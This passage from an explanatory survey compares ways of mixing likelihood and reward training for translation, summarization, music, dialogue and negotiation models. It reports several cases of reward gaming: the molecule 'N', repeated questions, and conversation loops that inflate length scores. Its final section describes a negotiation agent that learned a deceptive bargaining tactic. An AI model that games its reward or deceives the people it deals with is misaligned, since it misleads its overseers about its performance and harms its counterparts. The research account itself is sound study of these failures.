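| 0.002 | 0.12 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The translator's gaps in score were probably wider, because changing one word affects the score of a ten-word sentence much more than that of a 53-word summary. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, noted that BLEU varies more among candidate translations of short sentences than of long ones.

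As the model becomes more certain during training, its samples come to resemble its greedy output, and the difference between their scores approaches zero. The likelihood term then supplies a growing share of the gradient, even though its weight is fixed.

### Reward scale and text length

Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the reward gradient by 100. Using a BLEU score of 30 instead of 0.30 therefore changes the effective weighting of reward to likelihood from 59 to 1 to 5,900 to 1, even though the formula and published weight stay the same.

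Normalizing for length can have a similar effect. The losses of Google's translator and the news summarizer sum the log-probabilities of all the words. In their reward loss, Edunov and colleagues instead divided each candidate's log-probability by its word count to make long and short candidates comparable. Each word in a 20-word candidate then receives a twentieth of the gradient it would get from a plain sum. If the likelihood loss is still a sum, its relative weight is twenty times higher.

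Even within one training run, the effective weight of the likelihood term differs between sentences. Suppose the candidates for a short sentence have BLEU scores from 0.2 to 0.8, and those for a long sentence from 0.30 to 0.36. The gaps between scores are about ten times as wide for the short sentence, so reward dominates there and likelihood has more influence on the long one. In one experiment, Edunov and colleagues divided the scores of each candidate set by the difference between its highest and lowest score, which would give both sets in the example a range of 1.

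### Reward gradients cancel across samples

Comparing single words still overstates the influence of the reward, because each parameter update averages gradients over many texts, and reward gradients from different samples often point in opposite directions.

In an invented example, a translation can begin with "The" or "A", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Human translators choose "The" 80 percent of the time, but translations that begin with "A" score slightly better. Of those that begin with "A", 60 percent beat the baseline by 0.10 and 40 percent fall short of it by 0.10. Of those that begin with "The", 40 percent beat it by 0.10 and 60 percent fall short by 0.10.

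Each sampled translation pushes the logit of "A" up or down by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. Sixty percent of the samples push it up and 40 percent push it down, so the average push is only 0.01 up. Each human translation pushes the logit by 0.5, down for the 80 percent with "The" and up for the 20 percent with "A", so the average push is 0.3 down. The reward gradient is therefore a tenth of the likelihood gradient for a single text and a thirtieth of it over a large batch. With the translator's weights, the reward gradient is about six times the likelihood gradient for a single text and about twice it over a large batch.

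The reward is still stronger, so the model continues to move towards "A". It stops when the two average pushes are equal. If $q$ is the probability of "The", this happens at

$$\lambda\,(0.8 - q) = \omega \times 0.04 \times q\,(1 - q)$$

where 0.04 is the difference in average reward between the two openings. Different weights give these end points:

| Reward weight to likelihood weight | Final probability of "The" |
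|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.80 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 59 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 624 to 1 | 0.03 |
| Reward only | 0 |

A model trained to convergence on likelihood already matches the human proportions fairly well, so the likelihood term has little net effect at first. It pulls the model back more strongly as reward training moves the model away from human usage, and its weight determines how far the model can go. When the reward is weighted 624 to 1 against the likelihood term, a reward difference of 0.04 almost eliminates a word that people use four times out of five.

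### Experiments that varied the mixture

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), a different group from Google's, tested several weights on the same system in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They used the Transformer, a newer network design that relies on attention instead of recurrence, and trained it on 4.5 million English-German and 24 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. After likelihood training, they continued with a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight $\alpha$ on likelihood and $1 - \alpha$ on reward. They tried $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.3 worked best. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over at least five runs.

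| Training | English to German | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Then reward only | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Then mixture, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Keeping the likelihood term accounted for between a third and a half of the improvement over the likelihood model, but all the gains were below one BLEU point. Likelihood training on additional text helped more. Adding about 11 million sentence pairs in which a model had written one side raised the Chinese-English score from 24.29 to 26.13. Training with the mixed objective on the enlarged data then raised it to 26.73.

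Wu, Tian and colleagues multiplied the BLEU reward by the length of the reference, so the nominal ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 makes likelihood look more influential, relative to Google's system, than it was. A translation with a BLEU of 0.30 and a 25-word reference earns 7.5, which makes the ratio 17.5 to 1 at the first word. They also found no benefit from a learned baseline. Without one, the gradient is multiplied by the whole 7.5 instead of the small gap between the reward and the baseline, although much of it cancels between samples.

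Edunov and colleagues also arrived at a likelihood weight of 0.3, for German-English translation with 160,000 sentence pairs. The agreement is a coincidence, since one group multiplied its reward by length and the other divided its log-probabilities by length. The reward loss of Edunov and colleagues was the expected risk over a set of candidates, much like the minimum risk training of Shen and colleagues. Their likelihood loss used label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over the whole vocabulary to discourage overconfident predictions.

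They compared three ways of mixing the losses:

- The weighted mixture adds the two losses for every sentence.
- The random mixture picks one of the two losses for each sentence by chance.
- The constrained mixture compares the current model's likelihood loss on the human translation with that of a fixed, likelihood-trained model. If the current model does at least as well, the sentence gets a reward update, and otherwise a likelihood update.

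| Training | BLEU, validation | BLEU, test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 33.11 | 32.21 |
| Reward only | 33.55 | 32.45 |
| Weighted mixture, likelihood weight 0.3 | 33.91 | 32.85 |
| Constrained mixture | 33.77 | 32.79 |
| Random mixture | 33.70 | 32.61 |

In a related comparison, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10. The weighted mixture's lead of 0.40 over reward training alone is therefore probably real, but its lead of 0.06 over the constrained mixture could easily be noise. On the Gigaword headline validation set, the weighted mixture also beat reward training alone, by 0.08 points in ROUGE-1, 0.71 in ROUGE-2 and 0.32 in ROUGE-L.

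In both translation studies, the mixture achieved a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, but in news summarization the likelihood term had lowered ROUGE scores. In translation, the term seems to have made the reward easier to optimize, perhaps by reducing noise or overfitting. Neither translation study collected human ratings of the mixtures, so the weight of 0.3 that gave the best BLEU score may not give the translations readers prefer.

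The best mixture also depends on the starting model. Weighted training raised test BLEU by 0.64 points when it started from a model trained with label smoothing, but by only 0.33 when it started from one trained with the plain likelihood loss. Edunov and colleagues believe the smoothed model's less extreme probabilities make it a better starting point.

### A reference among the candidates is no substitute

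Edunov and colleagues found that including the human translation among the candidates, as Shen and colleagues had done, could destabilize training. The model learned to give low probabilities to nearly everything, with a slightly higher probability for the human translation, and the candidates it generated became useless.

The risk loss permits this because it depends only on the candidates' relative probabilities. If the human translation has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the other candidate $10^{-9}$, the human translation gets 91 percent of the weight. If both probabilities fall by a factor of a million, it still gets 91 percent, but the likelihood loss rises by 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Adding a likelihood term therefore prevents the collapse.

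### Weights that adapt to the model

The constrained mixture is an early example of a weight that depends on the model's performance. It uses likelihood training only for sentences on which the model has become worse than it was before reward training. Its weakness is that it treats a tiny loss of likelihood the same as a large one.

Prefix-RFT, the 2025 method of Huang and colleagues, sets the weight on a demonstration's opening according to the reward. In a group of eight solutions, if the one that continues the opening is correct and $k$ of the model's other seven are correct too, the opening's margin over the group average is

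$$1 - \frac{k + 1}{8} = \frac{7 - k}{8}$$

The weight starts at 0.875 and falls by one eighth for each of the $k$ solutions that the model gets right on its own. If the continued solution is wrong, the margin is $-k/8$, and training makes the demonstration's opening less probable, which a fixed positive likelihood weight can never do.

This rule removes some of the tuning, because the weight adjusts automatically as the model improves. Prefix-RFT scored higher than the unified fine-tuning of Liu and colleagues, which keeps a constant likelihood weight. But the two methods also differ in how they choose the openings and which words they train on, so the adaptive weight may not explain the higher score.

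### A tuning procedure

A researcher who wants to use a mixed objective on a new task can find a reasonable weight as follows:

1. Fix the reward scale, the baseline and the treatment of length. Changing any of them later means tuning the weight again.
2. Sample several texts for each of a few hundred inputs from the likelihood-trained model, and calculate the typical gap between reward and baseline.
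3. Choose a first weight from the effective ratio. With a typical gap of 0.04, a reward weight of 1 and a target ratio of 5 to 1, the likelihood weight is 0.04 / 5 = 0.008.
4. Run short experiments at that weight and at values three and ten times higher and lower. Add one run on the reward alone and one that continues likelihood training alone.
5. For each run, record the reward, the perplexity on held-out human text, the length of the output, and a score that played no part in training. Read a random set of samples from each.
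6. Measure the gap again late in the best run. If it has fallen sharply, a smaller likelihood weight in the later stages may be worth testing.

The target ratio in step 3 is only a starting point. A more accurate method is to average the gradient of each loss over a large batch and then compare the sizes of the averages, because this accounts for cancellation.

If the likelihood weight is too low, the reward goes up but perplexity on human text rises steeply, and the output begins to show the flaws of reward-only training, such as truncated endings, repeated phrases, or texts that always run to the maximum length. If the weight is too high, the reward barely moves and the samples look like those from continued likelihood training alone. In between, several weights may give nearly the same automatic scores, and human readers then have to choose among them.

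### The term and the model's own mistakes

Even a well-chosen weight limits only some kinds of change, because the likelihood loss covers only human text.

The table shows an invented example that uses the kind of fragment the reward-only summarizer produced. It gives next-word probabilities before and after reward training in two contexts, one from a human summary and one generated by the model.

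| Context | Next word | Original model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: "Hamilton finished ahead of" | "Rosberg" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model: "To lead 2,000 laps. In" | "Bahrain" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Model: "To lead 2,000 laps. In" | "the" | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Model: "To lead 2,000 laps. In" | full stop | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The likelihood loss on "Rosberg" is 0.51 for both models, so the likelihood term is no higher after the change. A divergence penalty does register it, because it covers the model's own output. In the second context, the KL divergence is

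$$0.90 \log\frac{0.90}{0.01} + 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.50} + 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.49} \approx 3.8$$

With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, this word lowers the reward by about 0.19 points, which is larger than most differences in ROUGE between two summaries of the same article.

The likelihood term does make the model less likely to enter such contexts, because any probability it gives to a strange word must come from other words, including the human one, but the penalty is small. Suppose that, at every word of a human text, reward training moves 2 percent of the probability to words that lead into a fragment. The likelihood loss would rise by only 0.02 per word, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.4. Yet the chance of avoiding such words 50 times in a row would be $0.98^{50}$, or 36 percent, so almost two thirds of 50-word summaries would contain at least one.

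The divergence penalty has the opposite weakness. Suppose that the original model uses two good phrasings equally often, and reward training reduces the probability of one to 0.001. The KL divergence is 0.69 and would not exceed that even if the phrasing disappeared. If people still use both phrasings equally, the average likelihood loss rises by 2.8, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The likelihood term therefore protects phrasings that people use but the model might drop, and the penalty discourages output that the original model would rarely have produced.

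### Sequence Tutor's divergence penalty

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used a divergence penalty in this way while other groups were developing mixed losses. They argued that in earlier systems, including MIXER, likelihood training only provided a starting point, which reward training then overwrote. Their method keeps a fixed copy of the likelihood-trained network and maximizes

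$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\bigr] - D\bigl(p_{\text{trained}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}\bigr)$$

where the constant $c$ sets the influence of the original model. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto p_{\text{original}}(y)\, \exp\bigl(R(y)/c\bigr)$$

With $c = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes a sequence 7.4 times as probable relative to the others. A sequence that is a million times less probable than another under the original model needs almost seven extra points to become equally probable.

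The main experiment was on melodies. The network first learned from 30,000 songs, then received rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key and avoiding excessive repetition. Jaques and colleagues knew that these rules only partly described good music, so they wanted the network to retain what it had learned from the songs.

Training on the rules alone lowered the average log-probability of the chosen notes under the original network to −3.65. That is a probability of about one in 38, and the network had 38 options at each step. Measured by the original network, the melodies were practically random, even though training had started from that network. All three versions of Sequence Tutor stayed closer to the original network over three million training steps. They also reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated passages from 63 percent to almost zero.

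In 192 ratings from Mechanical Turk, listeners significantly preferred the melodies of all three versions to those of the likelihood model. The comparison did not include melodies from the reward-only network, so it doesn't show how much the penalty improved the music. One version added only the original network's log-probability to the reward, without the rest of the divergence. Listeners liked its melodies about as much as those of the best version with the full penalty.

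A second experiment, on the design of drug-like molecules, showed that a divergence penalty gives little protection against bad outputs to which the original model already assigns high probability. The network learned to earn rewards by repeatedly writing the single-atom molecule "N" or by writing long chains of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for short sequences and long carbon chains. Even then, the network tended to produce simple, carbon-rich molecules, partly because carbon was very common in the training data.

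### InstructGPT's two safeguards

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined a divergence penalty with a likelihood term to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that follows users' instructions. They first trained GPT-3 by likelihood on human demonstrations, then used PPO to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{demonstrations}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\text{trained}}(z)\bigr]$$

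Here $r$ is a reward model trained on human rankings, $p_{\text{demonstrations}}$ is the model after the demonstration stage, and $z$ is a text from GPT-3's original pretraining data. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.02 and the likelihood weight $\gamma$ was 27.8. This $\gamma$ is more than 1,600 times the weight in Google's translator, but the comparison means very little because the rewards, the texts and the training algorithm were all different.

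The likelihood term also had a different purpose from the one in the news summarizer. It applied to general text, mostly from the internet, and was meant to preserve skills that reward training damaged. Without it, the model became worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage, completing everyday scenarios and translating French into English.

Ouyang and colleagues then varied each safeguard separately on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Likelihood weights of 20 or more reversed the losses on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension, with only a small reduction in reward. Raising the penalty coefficient instead, up to 2.0 (100 times its usual value), never fully reversed the losses and greatly reduced the reward. For this test they measured divergence from the original GPT-3, so the penalty fell short even though it pulled the model towards a network that still had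 the lost skills.

The result makes sense because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the reward-training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and rarely resembled a reading test. The pretraining texts cover a much wider range of language. This suggests that the choice of text for the likelihood term matters at least as much as its weight.

At larger model sizes, the chosen weight reduced the declines in performance on all the affected tests, but the full model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The smallest model trained with the likelihood term also did slightly worse than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, while the other reward-trained models did better than GPT-3.

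Adding the likelihood term made little difference to how often human raters preferred the model's answers, and their quality scores did not depend much on its exact weight. A team that tuned the weight on those ratings alone could have set it to zero without noticing the damage to the model's other skills.

Developers without the original pretraining data have to compute the likelihood term on other text. *Safe RLHF* (2023) keeps both safeguards but computes this term on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. This probably protects fewer skills, since Alpaca covers a narrower range of text than the pretraining data.

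The penalty needs tuning too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05 in its experiments. A lower coefficient of 0.0325 worked better with a larger reward model of 70 billion parameters, which fits earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to exploit. Lowering the coefficient did not help with smaller reward models. Results were similar across reward models with very different score ranges, so PPO may be less sensitive to reward scale than the calculation for REINFORCE suggests.

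Unified fine-tuning uses one constant to set both the penalty and the likelihood weight. This saves a round of tuning, but developers can't strengthen the likelihood term without also tightening the penalty. In InstructGPT's two sweeps, the adjustment that worked was strengthening the likelihood term alone.

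## Rewarding simulated conversations from a pretrained start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot by likelihood on film subtitles, then let two simulated agents talk to each other and rewarded replies that kept the conversation going. Part of that reward was the reply's probability under the original likelihood-trained model, whereas a mixed objective keeps likelihood in the loss.

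### Dull replies and loops

Chatbots trained by maximum likelihood tend to answer almost anything with "I don't know" because the phrase is common in the training data and fits most messages. Suppose 100 people answer "Where did you go last night?" Ninety each name a different place, and ten say "I don't know." A model that fits these answers perfectly gives each place a probability of 1 percent and "I don't know" 10 percent. Beam search looks for the most probable reply, so it picks "I don't know", even though only ten people said it.

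When two such chatbots talk to each other, they can also get stuck in a loop. In one published sample, an agent says it is going to the restroom, the other replies "See you later", and both repeat that line from then on. Li and colleagues blamed likelihood training, which teaches the model to predict one reply at a time and ignores how that reply affects the rest of the conversation.

The system that produced the sample already had a way to reduce dull replies. It generated candidates with beam search and reranked them partly by how well each one predicted the message it answered. "I don't know" ranks lower because it could answer many messages and so doesn't predict any particular one. Reranking made single replies less dull but evidently did not stop the loops.

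### Three stages of training

The first stage used ordinary likelihood training to fit an encoder-decoder with attention to about 80 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. The model learned to predict each line from the two lines before it.

The second stage turned the reranking score into a reward. For a reply $a$ to a message $q$, the score is

$$m(a) = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p_{\text{sup}}(a \mid \text{last two turns}) + \frac{1}{N_q} \log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

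where $N_a$ and $N_q$ are the lengths of the reply and the message, and $p_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised model from the first stage. The backward model $p_{\text{back}}$ learned from the same kind of pairs with input and target swapped. Li and colleagues call this score mutual information. Its second term exists only once the reply is complete, so a decoder cannot use it to choose words one at a time, but REINFORCE can use it as a reward for the finished reply.

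They added this stage to avoid starting the simulations with a model that mostly produced dull replies, which would have given reward training little variety to learn from. The stage followed a MIXER-style schedule that ended with REINFORCE on every word of the reply. A separate network estimated the baseline from the message and the generated reply. The paper does not specify whether this network's input included the whole reply, which would bias the gradient, or only the words before the one being chosen.

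In the third stage, two simulated agents conversed. The program gave the first agent a message from the training data, passed its reply to the second agent, and continued in turn. The gradient was

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_{i} \nabla \log p_\theta(a_i \mid \text{last two turns}) \sum_{j=1}^{T} R(a_j)$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $R(a_j)$ is the reward for turn $j$. Every reply gets credit for the whole conversation. A question that leads to three lively replies therefore becomes more probable even if it scores poorly by itself, which likelihood training cannot achieve. A weak reply in a good conversation also becomes more probable, just as a poor word does in a good sentence.

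In another curriculum, the simulations began with two turns and grew to at most five. The program generated five candidate replies at each step. Following up every candidate for five turns would produce 3,125 conversations, which explains why Li and colleagues stopped there. An opening such as "Why?" gives an agent no content to respond to, so from 10 million messages they kept as openings the 0.8 million that were least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about" from the model.

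### Policy gradients or Q-learning

Li and colleagues rejected Q-learning, the main alternative to policy gradients, because they considered likelihood-trained parameters an unsuitable starting point for it. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. A likelihood-trained network produces probabilities instead, which can differ from those rewards by orders of magnitude. For example, it may give a reply a probability of 0.001 when the conversation that follows would earn 5 points. A policy gradient needs a network that produces probabilities, so it can start from the likelihood-trained one.

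Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, did start Q-learning from a likelihood-trained dialogue model, and reported that this made the estimates less noisy. One version of their method also shows how to reconcile the two scales. It adds the pretrained model's log-probability to the reward, so the value of choosing word $w$ after the text $s$ is

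$$\Psi(s, w) = \frac{R(s, w)}{c} + \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(w \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{w'} \exp \Psi(s', w')$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $w$, $c$ sets the influence of the pretrained model and $\gamma$ discounts the future. If every reward is zero, the solution is $\Psi = \log p_{\text{pretrained}}$. The sum in the last term then adds up the probabilities of all possible next words, which gives one, and the logarithm of one is zero. The pretrained log-probabilities are thus already correct for zero reward, and training only has to add the effect of the rewards. The 2016 objection therefore applies to plain Q-learning but not to every method that estimates values.

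### Three hand-written rewards

The reward for each simulated reply was a weighted sum of three scores:

$$R(a) = 0.25\, r_1 + 0.25\, r_2 + 0.5\, r_3$$

- Ease of answering, $r_1$, is high when the supervised model is unlikely to respond to the reply with a dull phrase. Li and colleagues wrote a list of eight such phrases, and $r_1$ is the negative of their average log-probability per word.
- Information flow, $r_2$, is the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the encoder's representations of the agent's new turn and its own previous turn. Identical turns score 0, and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.69.
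- Semantic coherence, $r_3$, is the mutual-information score $m(a)$ from the second stage. Li and colleagues included it because a reply could earn the other two rewards and still be ungrammatical or off the subject.

The first part of $r_3$ is the reply's log-probability under the supervised model. By the third stage the loss has no likelihood term, but replies with low probability under that model still receive less reward. Zhang and Lapata's fluency score later served the same purpose in sentence simplification.

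The table gives invented values for three replies to "How old are you?"

| | "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | "I don't know what you are talking about." | "16 why asking you sixteen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering, $r_1$ | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Similarity to own previous turn | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Information flow, $r_2$ | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Coherence, log-probability of the reply | −2.0 | −1.2 | −8.0 |
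| Coherence, log-probability of the message | −2.5 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Weighted total | −1.08 | −2.04 | −3.85 |
| Total without the reply's own probability | −0.08 | −1.44 | 0.15 |

The supervised model gives the dull reply the highest probability per word, so a chatbot that followed likelihood alone would choose it. The engaging reply scores highest on the full reward because it is easier to answer, adds something new and fits the question. If the reward left out the reply's own probability, the scrambled words would score highest.

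All three totals are negative, so without a baseline, REINFORCE would lower the probability of every sampled reply, and the worst replies would be lowered most. The published formula for the second stage includes a baseline, but the formula for the simulated conversations does not.

The protection is limited because the score is an average over the words of the reply, so a single strange word lowers it less in a longer reply. If one word in an eight-word reply drops in probability from 0.14 to 0.0025, its log-probability falls by 4 and the total reward falls by 0.5 × 4 / 8 = 0.25, which a one-point gain in ease of answering would offset.

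The likelihood score is also only half of a divergence penalty and lacks the other half, which rewards varied output. The most probable reply therefore scores highest, and that reply may well be dull. The reward relies on the backward probability and the ease-of-answering score to counteract this.

### Better conversations, similar single replies

Li and colleagues compared the final model with the supervised model and with a mutual-information system. To measure conversation length, they simulated conversations from 1,000 messages, limiting each to fewer than eight turns. They measured diversity as the number of distinct words, or distinct two-word sequences, divided by the total number of words generated. They calculated BLEU on 2,500 message-reply pairs with one human reference each.

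| | Supervised | Mutual information | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turns | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The increase in length is weaker evidence than it looks. The program ended a conversation when an agent produced one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same agent shared more than 80 percent of their words. The first rule closely matches the ease-of-answering reward, and the second matches the information-flow reward. A model that learned to avoid those phrases and reword its previous turn would score well on length even if the conversation was poor.

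The reward did not include BLEU. Li and colleagues expected BLEU to fall because they had not trained the model to predict the human reply. The model's score was lower than the mutual-information system's but slightly higher than the supervised model's, so reward training did not reduce the overlap with human replies below its original level. All three scores are tiny because a message has many good replies and the test compares the output with only one. They did not report perplexity, which would have tested more directly whether the model's language had drifted.

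The human judgments are the best evidence. In three tests, three crowdworkers compared each pair of outputs from the reward-trained model and the mutual-information system. The first two tests each covered 500 single replies, and the third covered 200 simulated conversations of five turns.

| Question | Reward-trained better | Mutual information better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
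| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The four-point lead for single replies shows no clear difference, because its standard error is also about four points if each message is counted once. The 60-point lead for whole conversations is far too large to be chance. This pattern fits the training, which rewarded how the conversation later went. In the published samples, the mutual-information system answers "What's your full name?" with "I have no idea", while the reward-trained model answers "What's yours?" The second reply keeps the conversation going but doesn't answer the question either.

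This result comes from judges who read conversations between simulated agents, the same situation in which the model had trained. Nobody tested the model in conversation with people. In the diversity test and the sample conversations, the mutual-information system was the old reranker, not the model from the second stage of training. If the judges' comparison also used the reranker, some of the improvement could come from the second stage instead of the simulated conversations. Li and colleagues also reported no run without the likelihood score in the reward, so the score's contribution is unknown.

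### The loop the rewards missed

The reward-trained agents could still get stuck repeating themselves. In one simulation, the first agent asks "What's your name?" and the second answers "Daniel." The first then asks "How old are you?" and the second answers "Twelve. What's your name?" The agents repeat the last three lines indefinitely, swapping roles each time.

None of the rewards discourages this loop. Each line is easy to answer and fits the one before it. The information-flow score compares an agent's turn only with its own previous turn, and in the loop those always differ. Since the cycle has three lines and the agents alternate, an agent repeats itself only after six turns, but the training simulations ended after five. The model's input also covered only the last two turns, so it left out the earlier answers. The length measure would count the loop as a success because the loop contains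 no dull phrase and no pair of similar consecutive turns.

Li and colleagues also found that the model sometimes switched to a less relevant subject, and they described a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. They admitted that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that real rewards from people would be better. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Li's dissertation, adds that such rewards are costly and hard to collect at scale.

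Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, gave a clearer example of the same weakness. They too began with a likelihood-trained model and rewarded simulated conversations, but neither their loss nor their rewards included a likelihood score. One reward was for asking questions, and the model trained with word-level REINFORCE quickly learned to repeat a single question.

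Crowdworkers then chatted with the bots and rated quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to their own messages, each from 1 to 7. Of the ten bots trained on single rewards, the bot with one question had the lowest total rating, 9.80, but the longest chats. Conversation length can therefore mislead even when one speaker is human.

Saleh and colleagues combined five scores to make the reward harder to exploit: positive sentiment, asking questions, similarity to the user's message, low repetition, and low toxicity. The model trained with REINFORCE still received a total of 13.84, compared with 14.27 for the likelihood model it started from. Relevance rose by 0.33 points, but diversity fell by 0.76. A version that also applied the rewards to a numerical plan for each whole reply scored 14.49, which is 0.22 above the likelihood model, though that difference may be noise.

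### Replacing hand-written rewards

Li's group had by then replaced its own rewards with a learned one. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish human replies from generated ones. The chatbot's reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human had written the reply. Because the discriminator learned from examples, nobody had to list the properties of a good conversation.

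This reward made it harder to keep the chatbot to human language. When the chatbot trained on the reward alone, its perplexity shot up after a few hours, even though it had started from a likelihood-trained model. Li and colleagues explained that once the chatbot deteriorates, the discriminator identifies all its replies as fake. Much like an untrained decoder, the chatbot then has no useful reward to learn from.

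They therefore followed every reward update with an update on a human reply, which they gave a reward of 1. With that reward and no baseline, the second update is ordinary likelihood training, so the method alternates between reward updates and likelihood updates. This second update may have been less necessary with the 2016 reward because that reward included the probability from a fixed supervised model, while the discriminator kept changing, but no experiment tested this explanation.

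Judges preferred the new system's single replies to a mutual-information system's by 62 to 18 percent, and its conversations by 72 to 10 percent. The 2016 model had won by a similar margin on conversations but had hardly improved single replies. The learned reward therefore seems to have covered qualities that the hand-written one missed, although the two studies used different samples and the later study's conversations were shorter.

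Other researchers took rewards from people. *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) describes a chatbot that learns from users' feedback during the conversation. Jaques and colleagues based rewards on people's reactions to more than 40 chatbots, such as the sentiment of their messages and how long they kept chatting. They trained on the stored conversations, with a divergence penalty to protect the language. *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (2018) uses a simpler method to protect it. Reward training changes only the network that selects the kind of reply, and the network that writes the words stays frozen.

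Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2023) still used hand-written rewards in *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*. They rewarded replies for being unlike dull phrases, expressing surprise, being long and asking questions. Their program estimated the future reward of several candidate replies and trained the chatbot to maximize the likelihood of the best one. They used nearly the same four quantities as automatic measures of success, so this evaluation was circular, like the 2016 length test. But ten people also chatted with the bots, and their average rating for how engaging the GPT-2 version was rose from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2.

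By 2025, the reward for single replies usually came from models trained on human rankings, and the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes efforts to extend such training to whole conversations. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model acts as the judge, scoring each turn from 0 to 1 for consistency with the speaker's assigned character or earlier statements. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) rewards only the final outcome of simulated conversations, while *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) converts such outcomes into a separate reward for each turn to identify which turns helped.

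*MIMESIS* (2026) keeps the simulated partner but trains it separately to behave like a user, then freezes it. The agent earns rewards for completing tasks in conversation with this simulator, and the loss is computed only on the agent's words. Because the simulator never changes, the agent cannot raise its reward by training the simulator to give easier replies.

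## Alternating supervised and reward updates in negotiation

A negotiation already has a score to use as a reward, whereas chatbot designers have to invent a reward for good conversation. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to bargain in English and rewarded them with the value of the items they won. To keep the agents' language human, the paper alternated between reward updates on simulated negotiations and likelihood updates, usually called supervised updates, on human negotiations.

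### The bargaining task

Two players see the same collection of five to seven books, hats and balls and negotiate by text chat over how to divide it. Each player has private values for the items, which always add up to 10 points for the whole collection. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. Both score zero if they give up without a deal, which they may do after ten turns, or if they report different deals at the end.

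In one published negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball, the hats were worth 5 points each to a reward-trained agent and the other items were worth nothing. To the other player, each book was worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball were worth 2. The agent began by asking for the books as well as the hats, then gave up the books as if making a concession. It took the hats and scored 10, and the other player took everything else and scored 6. Lewis and colleagues call this tactic deception, and nobody had programmed the agent to use it.

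Workers on Mechanical Turk supplied 5,808 dialogues based on 2,236 scenarios. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. About 80 percent ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

### A learning agent and a frozen partner

Lewis and colleagues first trained a recurrent network by maximum likelihood for 30 passes through the data. Given the values one player assigned to the items, it learned to predict both players' words and the final division of the items. The agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

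They then made two copies of it. One copy learned by REINFORCE from its negotiations with the other, which stayed frozen. After each simulated negotiation, the gradient for the learning agent was

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_{t \in A} \gamma^{T-t}\,(r - \mu)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, g)$$

where $A$ is the set of positions at which the agent itself was writing, $g$ is its list of items and values, $r$ is its score, and $\mu$ is the running average of earlier scores. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end. Suppose that the agent scores 8 when the average is 6. The last word of a 50-word dialogue then gets a weight of 2, a word 20 places earlier gets 0.72, and the opening words get about 0.15. An agent may therefore learn how to close a deal faster than how to open one.

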